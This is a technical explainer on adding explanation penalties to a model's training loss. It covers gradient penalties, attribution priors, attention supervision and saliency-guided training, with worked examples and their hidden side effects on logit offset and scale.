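# Hidden side effects of training models to give better explanations

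## Explanations, and why models are trained to give better ones

An explanation penalty is a term that developers add to a machine-learning model's training loss. They compute it from the model's explanation of its predictions, typically a map of the pixels or words that mattered, and it grows when that explanation is noisy, unstable or different from what a person would point to. Training lowers both the penalty and the prediction error by adjusting the same weights, so a penalty meant to improve the explanations can also change other properties of the model, including ones nobody measures.

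### From pixels to a loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network's input is 784 brightness values. The first layer computes 50 weighted sums of those values and sets the negative ones to zero. The second layer does the same with the 50 results to produce 30 numbers. The last layer combines those 30 into ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to a fixed total.

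Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) breaks it into two steps: raise e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, then divide each result by the sum of them all, which makes the results add up to one. With zᵢ for the logit of class i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Take an image of a 7 and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three candidate digits.

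| Digit | Logit | Probability | Doubled logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.016 |

Doubling the logits keeps the ranking and raises the network's confidence. Adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities, because the factor e⁵ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

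The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the 7, it is 0.41 with the original logits and 0.14 with the doubled ones, though the answer is "7" both times. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) explains that an optimiser that already gets every training label right can keep lowering this loss by enlarging the weights, and therefore the logits. The training error reaches zero once the correct logit is the highest for every image, but cross-entropy stays above zero until every correct class has probability one, which would take infinitely large weights. Any explanation penalty is therefore added to a training process that already tends to enlarge the weights and logits.

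### Attributions

An attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output or loss with respect to its input. For a single pixel, this measures how fast the output changes when that pixel is brightened slightly and the rest are left alone. One could test each of the 784 pixels in turn, but the algorithm that trains the network computes all the derivatives in one pass. Plotting their sizes as an image gives a heat map.

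Such maps can help reveal when a network relies on the wrong feature. Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST, a variant of the digit images with a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the swatch's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so it was 80 for every 7 and 180 for every 3. In the test images, the brightness was random. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary MNIST. When the network classified a test image of a 7 as a 3, the input gradient highlighted the swatch. A shortcut is a feature like this swatch, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

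However, the input gradient measures only the effect of small changes around one input. It can be close to zero even for a feature that decides the answer if the output has flattened out, for instance because one class already has nearly all the probability. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) gives this saturation as a reason to replace the plain gradient with one averaged along paths between the input and other examples from the data.

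Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, provide another kind of attribution without extra computation. In each layer, a transformer rebuilds the vector for every word (or image patch) as a weighted mix of vectors from all the words. These attention weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one. They can be read as an explanation, since a word with weight 0.4 had a larger part in the mix than a word with weight 0.05. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, describe this as the simplest approach for text and add that the evidence on its usefulness conflicts. One difficulty is that by the upper layers each vector already contains information from other words, so a large weight on a position need not mean that the word there contributed much.

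### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that can make one attribution better than another and that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers usually measure it as agreement with a rationale, the part of the input that a person marked as the reason for the label. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and most tests of it check whether the output depends on the features that the explanation highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and loses something.

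Guided Backprop, a once popular way of drawing heat maps, produces convincing maps that reveal little about what the model has learned. It works like the input gradient, except that it discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps show a crisp outline of the bird or digit in the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, until nothing it had learned was left. The Guided Backprop map did not change. They also trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise, and the map still marked most of the digit as relevant. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data. Plain input gradients changed in both tests, as they should.

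Nobody could have found this by looking at the maps. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible-looking explanation beside it, will take the explanation as the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

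### The joint objective

Training for better explanations means minimising two things at once:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is normally cross-entropy. The explanation loss measures how far the model's current explanation is from the one its developers want, and the penalty strength, λ, sets how much weight this loss gets. Ferreira and colleagues write the objective this way for text classifiers. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for image classifiers and for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. When the explanation loss relies on human rationales, the model needs them only during training.

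There are three families of explanation penalties. Gradient penalties penalise the size of the input gradient. Attribution priors penalise attributions that lack a chosen property, such as smoothness or agreement with a mask. Attention supervision trains the model to put more attention weight on the features that people marked.

At every training step, the optimiser computes the explanation with the current weights, scores it, and calculates how to change each weight to lower each term. It then changes each weight by the sum of the two adjustments, with the second multiplied by λ. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) points out that the two adjustments may conflict and leave the model with a poor compromise. The second adjustment also affects the model's predictions, because the network has no separate part for explanations and the heat map is computed from the same weights that make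 the prediction.

A value of λ means little outside its own experiment, because the two losses have no common unit. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which made their two loss terms similar in size. Erion and colleagues tried values between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹ for their image models.

### Why developers add the penalty

The oldest motive is to remove shortcuts. A label gives the answer but not the evidence that should lead to it. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, illustrates this with a parable about a boy whose father points out sports cars from a motorway bridge, and who concludes that sports cars are the red ones. Ross also gives a real medical example, in which a model of pneumonia risk learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, because they usually went straight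 to intensive care and the treatment worked. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern. Developers can use an explanation penalty to specify which evidence the model should ignore. In the digit example, they mark the corner swatch as irrelevant and penalise any input gradient there.

Other developers want steadier explanations. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) summarise criticisms that gradient and attention maps can be inconsistent or misleading, can shift with input changes irrelevant to the decision, and can be altered by an attacker through changes too small to see. Erion and colleagues prefer to train a model whose raw maps are smooth, by penalising differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. The alternative is to smooth a noisy map after training, which leaves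 the model unchanged and, they warn, may produce a map that is no longer faithful to it.

The same methods can give models expert knowledge that is hard to put into labels. To predict how cancers respond to drugs, Erion and colleagues penalised models for giving very different attributions to genes with related functions. To predict patient mortality from health data, they wanted a model that relies on a few measurements, so they penalised attributions spread thinly over many. The knowledge can also come from physics. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) cites work on locating crack tips in which the target explanation came from the stress field around the crack.

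For shortcuts, at least, the case rests on a conditional that Ross and colleagues state openly: if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them should bring the behaviour into line. If the explanations are not faithful, training can improve the explanation map without changing the reasons for the prediction. Recent authors are more cautious. Chen and colleagues treat the regions that people mark as weak, possibly incomplete guidance, and do not take overlap with them as proof that the model depends on what lies inside. Dembinsky and colleagues built a benchmark with planted shortcuts to test whether a model's behaviour changes when its explanations look better.

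### What counts as a side effect

Measuring the effects of an explanation penalty requires comparing the penalised model with an untreated twin, a model with the same design, training data and random seed, but trained without the penalty. A side effect is any difference from the twin in a property that the penalty does not explicitly target. Without the twin, the results of ordinary training could be mistaken for side effects. For example, if a penalised model is overconfident and its twin is just as overconfident, the penalty did not cause the overconfidence.

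Under this definition, even the benefit that developers hope for can be a side effect. A penalty on the gradient at the corner swatch directly targets only that gradient, and the network may or may not stop using the swatch to get its answers. If it does stop, the side effect is good. If its stated confidence becomes a worse guide to how often it is right, the side effect is bad. If all its logits rise by the same amount, the effect is neutral for anyone who reads only the probabilities, but not for a program that compares a raw logit with a fixed threshold.

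Researchers have derived or measured side effects on the offset and scale of the logits, calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), resistance to small deliberate changes of the input, the evidence the model uses, and the geometry of its hidden layers. In language models, the effects also include changes to the link between what a model writes about its reasons and what it does.

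Most of these side effects are easy to miss because developers tend to track only accuracy and the explanation score. Erion and colleagues, for example, considered the values of λ that kept their image models' test accuracy within 10% of the baseline, and chose the one with the lowest penalty. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), a model with an added explanation loss had validation accuracy comparable to the standard model's throughout training, but this doesn't show whether its other properties changed.

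A network's confidence can change without affecting its accuracy or the share of the heat map that falls on the digit. Doubling the digit network's logits raises its confidence that the image is a 7 from 0.665 to 0.867. Its answers stay the same, so its accuracy does too. The input gradients of its logits also double, but evenly across the image, so the digit's share of the heat map doesn't change.

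## How the three kinds of penalty enter training

To lower an explanation penalty, the optimiser must compute how the penalty changes with each weight. If the explanation is a derivative, such as the input gradient, this means taking a derivative of a derivative.

### One training step

A network small enough to follow by hand has one pixel x, one hidden unit and one logit z:

z = v × max(0, wx + b)

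The max is the ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero in most image networks. Let x = 1, w = 2, b = −1 and v = 3. In the forward pass, which computes the output from the input, the hidden unit is 1 and the logit is 3. The explanation is the input gradient, the rate at which the logit rises as the pixel brightens. While the unit is on, this rate is v × w = 6. If the penalty is the square of the gradient, the explanation loss is 36.

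The optimiser now uses the derivative of (vw)² with respect to each weight, which is 2v²w = 36 for w and 2vw² = 24 for v. Both are positive, so the penalty pushes w and v down, which lowers the logit.

In a real network, the software handles the second derivatives automatically. It records the operations of the backward pass that produced the input gradient, then runs backwards through that record as well. The code for such a penalty in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) is a single statement.

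ReLU networks make this awkward because their gradients change in jumps. In the example, the gradient vw doesn't contain b, so the penalty gives the optimiser no reason to change b. Yet b decides whether the unit is on. If b drops just below −2, the unit switches off and the penalty falls from 36 to 0 at once. The optimiser, which follows slopes, gets no warning of this step. Varga and colleagues point out that the same holds for a ReLU network of any size: the derivatives of its logits stay constant until some unit switches, so a penalty on them is a discontinuous function of the weights and never updates the biases. (A penalty on the loss or the log-probabilities does reach the biases, but only through the softmax.)

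They saw no training problems they could attribute to the jumps, and speculated that a single update rarely switches many units. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) analyses the jumps mathematically and argues that training on batches of examples makes instability less of a concern.

The flat stretches between jumps in the gradient also limit which layers a penalty can change. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply attribution penalties to a hidden layer. They split the model into an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a readout, which turns the activations into a score. They penalise the squared attribution of that score to an unwanted concept, such as an applicant's gender. If the readout is a ReLU network and the attribution is the plain gradient, the attribution doesn't vary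 with the activations until a unit switches. The penalty therefore trains the readout but not the encoder. If the attribution is instead the gradient multiplied by the activation, the penalty can train the encoder too.

The amount of computation a penalty needs depends mainly on how many outputs it covers. For the digit network, the derivatives of ten logits with respect to 784 pixels form a table of 7,840 numbers, called the Jacobian. Each backward pass computes one row, so, as Etmann notes, penalising the whole table multiplies the penalty's computation by the number of classes. Etmann also gives an algorithm that reduces running time by up to a third for some activation functions, including ReLU.

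Varga and colleagues avoid most of the computation by multiplying each logit by a random number, adding up the results and differentiating only the sum. On average, the squared length of that one gradient equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. With 2,000 training images from MNIST, this shortcut gave 97.79% test accuracy, compared with 97.76% for the full table.

### Gradient penalties

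The oldest explanation penalty was meant to improve generalization, not explanations. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun wanted a network whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, because they expected it to do better on new characters. They named the method double backpropagation and developed it further in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). According to Varga and colleagues, Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the derivatives by hand, which limited them to small networks, and other researchers have since rediscovered the idea several times.

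In its classical form, the method differentiates the loss ℓ with respect to the input x and penalises the squared length of the result:

total loss = ℓ + λ ‖∇ₓℓ‖²

Ross and colleagues differentiate something else. Their "right for the right reasons" loss takes the log-probabilities of all K classes, adds them up and differentiates the sum. A mask A then selects the features that count, with a 1 wherever a person has marked a feature as irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere:

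explanation loss = Σ_d ( A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ )²

The inner sum is over classes and the outer sum is over features, and training sums the result over examples. The penalty is zero when the mask is all zeros and covers every feature when the mask is all ones. Double backpropagation also covers every feature, but it differentiates a different quantity. Erion and colleagues restate the Ross penalty as a penalty on the gradient of the loss, but the two penalties are not interchangeable.

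Both gradients are weighted sums of the gradients of the logits. Varga and colleagues prove that, in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the gradient of class k's logit has weight pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The same algebra gives a weight of 1 − Kpₖ for the summed log-probabilities. The weights for the image of a 7 with three candidate digits are as follows.

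| Probabilities of 7, 3 and 1 | Weights in the loss gradient | Weights in the gradient of summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.33, 0.24, 0.09 | −1.00, 0.27, 0.73 |
| 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.13, 0.12, 0.02 | −1.60, 0.65, 0.95 |

As the network becomes more confident in the correct answer for an image, the weights in the loss gradient shrink towards zero, and double backpropagation stops acting on that image. The weights in the other column grow towards −2, 1 and 1, so the Ross penalty is strongest for confident predictions and zero when the network rates all classes equally. The weights in every row add up to zero, so a gradient shared by all the logits cancels out of both penalties, and neither penalty stops the network from moving all its logits together.

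Double backpropagation is hard to tune because its penalty fades. Varga and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0003 to 100. The best was 50 on 2,000 MNIST images and 1 on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They explain that the method is sensitive to λ because the penalty must vanish neither too quickly nor too slowly.

Ross and colleagues use log-probabilities because these worked best in their experiments, and they sum over all classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class. They shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and far from the boundary between two classes it should be small anyway. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the features marked as irrelevant, since the people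 who mark them can be wrong.

Only some images need masks. On a toy set of 5 by 5 pixel images, where either of two rules gave the right label, a network trained normally always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Masks on the corners of 50 images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to make it learn the other rule, as long as every batch included some of those images.

All these penalties measure gradients only at the training examples. A network could in principle satisfy them without becoming steadier, by being flat at each example and changing abruptly in between, like a staircase. Varga and colleagues looked for this in a network that learned a sine curve from 100 noisy points. A stronger penalty flattened the whole curve, not only the stretches around the points. To check that the network could form a staircase, they gave each point a twin 0.001 away with the same target value, and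 the network fitted them all. They conclude that the network can represent such solutions but the optimiser doesn't find them. The demonstration is convincing for a curve with one input, but an image has hundreds of inputs and far more space between examples.

### Attribution priors

An attribution prior needs attributions whose sizes are comparable across features. Plain gradients are poor at this because of saturation. Erion and colleagues use their own method, expected gradients. To explain an input x, it draws another example x′ from the data as a reference, picks a random point on the straight line between the two, and takes the gradient of the output f at that point. It then multiplies the gradient for each feature by the difference between x and x′ in that feature. The attribution is the average over many such draws:

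φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. The definition works whether f is a logit or a probability. An older method, integrated gradients, uses the same path but a single fixed reference, often a black image. With a black reference, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the method cannot mark those pixels as important. Averaging over real examples as references avoids this problem.

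Expected gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to the output for x minus the average output over the references. For example, a model with one feature might have an output that equals the feature up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the plain gradient is zero, so the feature wrongly appears not to matter. With a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path to x and 0 along the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. With a reference of 1, the attribution is 0. The average over the two references is 0.5, which equals the output of 1 minus the average reference output of 0.5.

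Using completeness in training would take a lot of computation if every step needed an accurate average, because integrated gradients take between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation. Erion and colleagues found that one reference and one random point per image are enough during training, since the errors average out over thousands of steps. This adds one gradient calculation per step, though the optimiser must still differentiate through the attribution, which requires second derivatives. The references can come from the same batch, which avoids loading extra data. Any single draw is noisy and may not satisfy completeness. To evaluate a finished model, they used 100 to 200 references.

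The smoothness prior adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically, a quantity known as total variation:

explanation loss = Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|

A row of four pixels with attributions 4, 0, 4 and 0 has a total variation of 12. The row 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same sum but a total variation of 0. The row 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0 has the same uneven pattern as the first, but its total variation is only 1.2. A model could therefore lower its penalty by shrinking all its attributions without changing its answers. To prevent this, Erion and colleagues divide each attribution map by its standard deviation before they compute the penalty. But the penalty then no longer depends on the overall size of the attributions. If f is a logit, doubling all the model's logits leaves the penalty unchanged.

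For sparsity, they first average the absolute attribution of each feature over the training examples, then compute the Gini coefficient of the averages, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. With φ̄ᵢ for the average of feature i and p for the number of features:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

The penalty is −2G, so training favours unequal shares among features. Four features with equal shares give G = 0. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give G = 0.45. If one feature has the entire share, G = 0.75, the maximum for four features.

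A more familiar way to get a sparse model is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights. Erion and colleagues object that this can favour the less sparse model, because a weight of w on a single feature is penalised more than half that total spread evenly over all the features. The Gini coefficient avoids this problem because it depends only on proportions. Like the normalised smoothness penalty, it doesn't constrain the overall scale. It also works on averages, so a model can still rely on an unusual set of measurements for a particular patient.

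### Attention supervision

A transformer computes its attention weights during the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate a penalty on them without second derivatives. The main expense is collecting the human rationales.

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT, an early transformer for text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of their pairs is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Apart from common words such as "a" and "he", the explanation shares four words with the pair: "dog" in each sentence, "swims" and "sleeping". Attention weights add up to one, so their targets must too. If each word is a single token, each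 of these four gets a target of 0.25 and every other word gets 0.

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads. The loss compares the attention weights aₕᵢ of each supervised head h with the targets dᵢ:

explanation loss = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

H is the number of supervised heads. The weights are only those of a special token at the start of the text, whose final vector the classifier uses for its prediction. Stacey and colleagues supervised the last layer because this worked better than supervising earlier ones. To choose the heads, they supervised each one alone, ranked the heads by how much the model gained, and then tried the best 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 together. They chose three so that the other heads could keep different roles. As a control, they shuffled the targets within each sentence, and the model did worse than with no supervision.

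Ferreira and colleagues also supervise the last layer, but they average the attention weights over all heads before taking the mean absolute difference from the target. The average can match the rationale even when individual heads attend to quite different words. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human attention to the model's. This penalty grows steeply when a marked word gets almost no attention, but it doesn't depend on how the remaining attention is spread over the unmarked words. Squared error does depend on that spread, and is larger when all the remaining attention falls on one full stop than when it is scattered. Stacey and colleagues tried both penalties and found that squared error worked better.

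Whichever distance developers choose, the loss sets a target only for the supervised layer's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the attention output. A transformer computes these weights from two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and uses them to combine a third set, called values. The loss sets no target for the values in the supervised layer or for the attention weights in the layers below it.

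### Saliency-guided training

A related procedure uses the model's explanation to alter the input, and then penalises the change in the output. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted less noisy gradient maps without asking anyone for rationales. At each step, their algorithm:

1. computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature and sorts the features by it;
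2. makes a copy of the input in which it masks the k features with the lowest gradients;
3. runs both versions through the network;
4. adds λ times the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities to the prediction loss.

In images, random values replace the masked pixels. In text, each masked word is replaced by the preceding word with a high gradient, which keeps the sentence at its original length. The right k depends on the data, and it can be large for MNIST because the images are mostly black background.

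The idea is that if a network gives the same output with and without a feature, its gradient for that feature should be near zero. Ismail and colleagues define the sort by raw value, which would mask features with strongly negative gradients first. But they reason that irrelevant features have gradients close to zero, which calls for sorting by absolute value.

The gradient is used only to choose the features and isn't part of the loss, so training needs no second derivatives. It does need a second forward pass and twice the memory. For a CIFAR-10 model, each epoch (one pass through the training data) took about 75 seconds instead of 24, and training needed 124 epochs instead of 118. This increased the total time from about 47 minutes to roughly two and a half hours.

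In *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024) test whether the procedure makes models harder to attack. They write the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which changes the size of the penalty. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image and 0.5 and 0.5 for the masked one, the divergence is 0.37 in the original direction and 0.51 in the reverse. The same λ therefore doesn't give the same penalty strength in the two papers.

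The procedure uses the model's own gradients to choose what to mask, so it has no information about which features are legitimate. In the digit images with a grey swatch in the corner, a network that relies on the swatch tends to have large gradients there. The algorithm then keeps the swatch and masks other pixels, so the penalty does not discourage the network from using the swatch.

### Choosing the penalty strength

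The usual way to set λ is to try several values and keep the one that does best on validation data. Stacey and colleagues did this with values from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and compared the resulting models by cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends partly on confidence, so their choice of λ can reflect changes that accuracy would miss. Ismail and colleagues report that λ = 1 worked in all their experiments.

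Choosing λ by validation accuracy can fail when the penalty is meant to remove a shortcut, because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut, and a model that uses it scores well. In that case, Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their experiments, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. With a much larger λ, the prediction loss became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

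For the smoothness prior on MNIST, Erion and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 because it gave the smoothest attributions among the values that kept the test error within 1% of the baseline. Accuracy fell from 99.25% to 98.36%, so the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images more than doubled, from 75 to about 164. They also used the test images to choose λ, so the accuracy on those images is not an independent check.

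The result doesn't carry over to other data. On CIFAR-10, the same 1% rule gave λ = 0.0001. The looser 10% rule gave λ = 0.001, which lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%. Accuracy collapsed at the next value in the search, 0.01, which had suited MNIST.

The MNIST rule uses two numbers, the total variation of the expected gradients and the test accuracy. Two models with the same values rank equally, even if one has logits ten times larger, is far more confident when it is wrong, or is easier to fool with a deliberate change to the image. The rule also doesn't measure whether the maps are smooth under a non-guided attribution method, whether the network relies on the same strokes of the digit as before, or how its hidden layers have changed. Erion and colleagues did measure accuracy on images with random noise, but they used it to test the finished models, not to choose λ.

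Fixing λ in advance also gives no guarantee about the explanation. Fel and colleagues describe the penalty as a substitute for a constraint, where the developer wants the lowest prediction loss among models whose violation stays below some limit. A finite λ does not necessarily enforce that limit, because the optimiser will keep using the forbidden evidence if doing so lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty term.

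### The penalties compared

| Penalty | Quantity differentiated with respect to the input | Target | Extra cost | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Loss | Zero gradient for all features | One backward pass to the input, then second derivatives | Gradients shared by all logits; images that the network already classifies with confidence |
| "Right for the right reasons" loss | Summed log-probabilities | Zero gradient for features marked irrelevant | As above, plus masks made by people | Gradients shared by all logits; all unmarked features |
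| Smoothness prior | Model output, at points between an input and a reference | Equal attributions for neighbouring pixels | One gradient calculation per step with a single reference, then second derivatives | Overall scale of the attributions; which part of the image matters |
| Sparsity prior | Model output, at points between an input and a reference | Most of the attribution on a few features | One gradient calculation per reference, then second derivatives | Overall scale of the attributions; which features dominate; reliance in individual cases |
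| Attention supervision | None; the forward pass supplies the attention weights | Rationale scaled to add up to one | Human rationales; no second derivatives | Values in the supervised layer; unsupervised heads; attention in lower layers |
| Saliency-guided training | Model output, only to choose what to mask | Same class probabilities after masking | Twice the memory and about three times as long per epoch; no second derivatives | Which features keep high gradients, and how high |

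## Raw scores: changes in offset and scale

Adding the same amount to all of a network's logits, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change its answers. Adding changes the offset but not the probabilities. Multiplying changes the scale, which makes the network more or less confident. Either change can alter the gradients of the logits, so an explanation penalty can fall while accuracy stays the same.

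### A shared offset

The added amount can be any function g(x) of the input, such as one that grows with an image's brightness. If every logit zᵢ becomes zᵢ + g(x), the factor exp(g(x)) cancels in softmax, as it does for a constant. The probabilities and the loss stay the same for every input, so their gradients do too. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g.

Suppose a network has one input x and two logits, 3x and x. Subtracting 2x from both gives x and −x. The gap between them is still 2x, so the predictions don't change. But the logit gradients go from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, and the sum of their squares falls from 10 to 2. A penalty on that sum therefore falls by 80%, even though the network behaves the same. The explanation of the second class also changes sign, so the feature now counts against that class instead of towards it.

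For K classes, with z̄ for the average logit, the sum splits into two parts:

Σₖ ‖∇zₖ‖² = K ‖∇z̄‖² + Σₖ ‖∇zₖ − ∇z̄‖²

Only the second part affects predictions. In the example, the change leaves it at 2 and reduces the first part from 8 to 0. A penalty on all the logit gradients is therefore smallest when the offset makes the average logit flat.

In a linear model, plain gradient descent always moves the offset this way. The cross-entropy updates sum to zero across the classes, so they leave the average of the class weights unchanged, while the explanation penalty shrinks it at every step. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, does the same. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida point out in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) that the two penalties are identical in a linear model, though they differ in a deep network. A linear twin trained with weight decay but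 without the explanation penalty would therefore show the same drift, so the drift would not count as a side effect of the explanation penalty.

Penalising a single logit gives a model more ways to reduce the penalty without changing its predictions. Varga and colleagues tried penalising only the gradient of the correct class's logit. Suppose the two logits for an example of the first class are 3x and x. Subtracting 3x from both gives 0 and −2x. The penalty is now zero and the heat map is blank, but the prediction depends on x as much as before.

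Penalising the average logit has the opposite weakness. *ROAD* (2026) deals with critics, networks that judge generated images and output many logits per image. If the gradients of those logits cancel, as they do for the logits x and −x, a penalty on their average has no effect, however sensitive each logit is. *ROAD* therefore penalises the gradients of all the logits, which brings back the preference for a flat average.

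The same change can affect attribution priors when the explained output is a logit. The earlier row of four pixels had attributions of 4, 0, 4 and 0, and its total variation was 6 after division by its standard deviation. If the network adds to every logit a function g with attributions of 0, 4, 0 and 0, the row becomes 4, 4, 4 and 0, and the normalised total variation falls to 2.3. The map is smoother, but the predictions and the prediction loss are unchanged. It is unknown whether optimisers make this change in practice.

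### Logit gradients as a hidden density model

If the gradients of the logits can be almost anything, it is odd that they usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that they describe the data more than the decision. A logit can be written as the sum of two terms:

zᵢ = log pᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

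The first term is the log-probability of class i given the image. The second is the same for all classes. If we read exp(zᵢ) as the unnormalised probability of seeing this image together with label i, the second term measures how common the image is. The classifier then contains a hidden density model, which describes how likely different images are, and the gradient of a logit shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of the class. Adding g(x) to every logit changes this density model but not the class probabilities.

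Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained one network with score matching, which brings the gradients of the hidden density closer to those of the real data. They trained a second to do the reverse and a third with a gradient penalty. To see what each hidden density contained, they started from random inputs and changed the pixels to raise one class's logit. They then used a separate classifier to predict the class of the resulting images.

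| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The network with the gradient penalty did best, though nobody had trained it to model the data, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. They also used each network's gradients to pick the pixels least relevant to the ordinary network, and replaced those pixels with the image's mean value. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were picked using gradients from the score-matched or penalised network than when they were picked using its own. This would be hard to explain if a network's logit gradients mainly recorded its own decisions. But score matching and the gradient penalty changed whole networks, including their accuracy, so the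 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offset.

They recommend avoiding logit gradients for interpretation, or else taking them only from penalised or score-matched models. They also warn about deletion tests, which remove pixels and record how far the output falls. If the output is a logit, the test measures the hidden density, so they recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

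Gradients of log-probabilities are unaffected by the offset. Since log pᵢ is the logit minus the shared term, adding any g(x) to the logits raises both equally and cancels. Mehrpanah and colleagues compute their attributions from log-probabilities, though they do so for consistency with the theory of training they build on. Using log-probabilities removes only the offset. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, two models with almost equal losses can have slopes that differ by 10.

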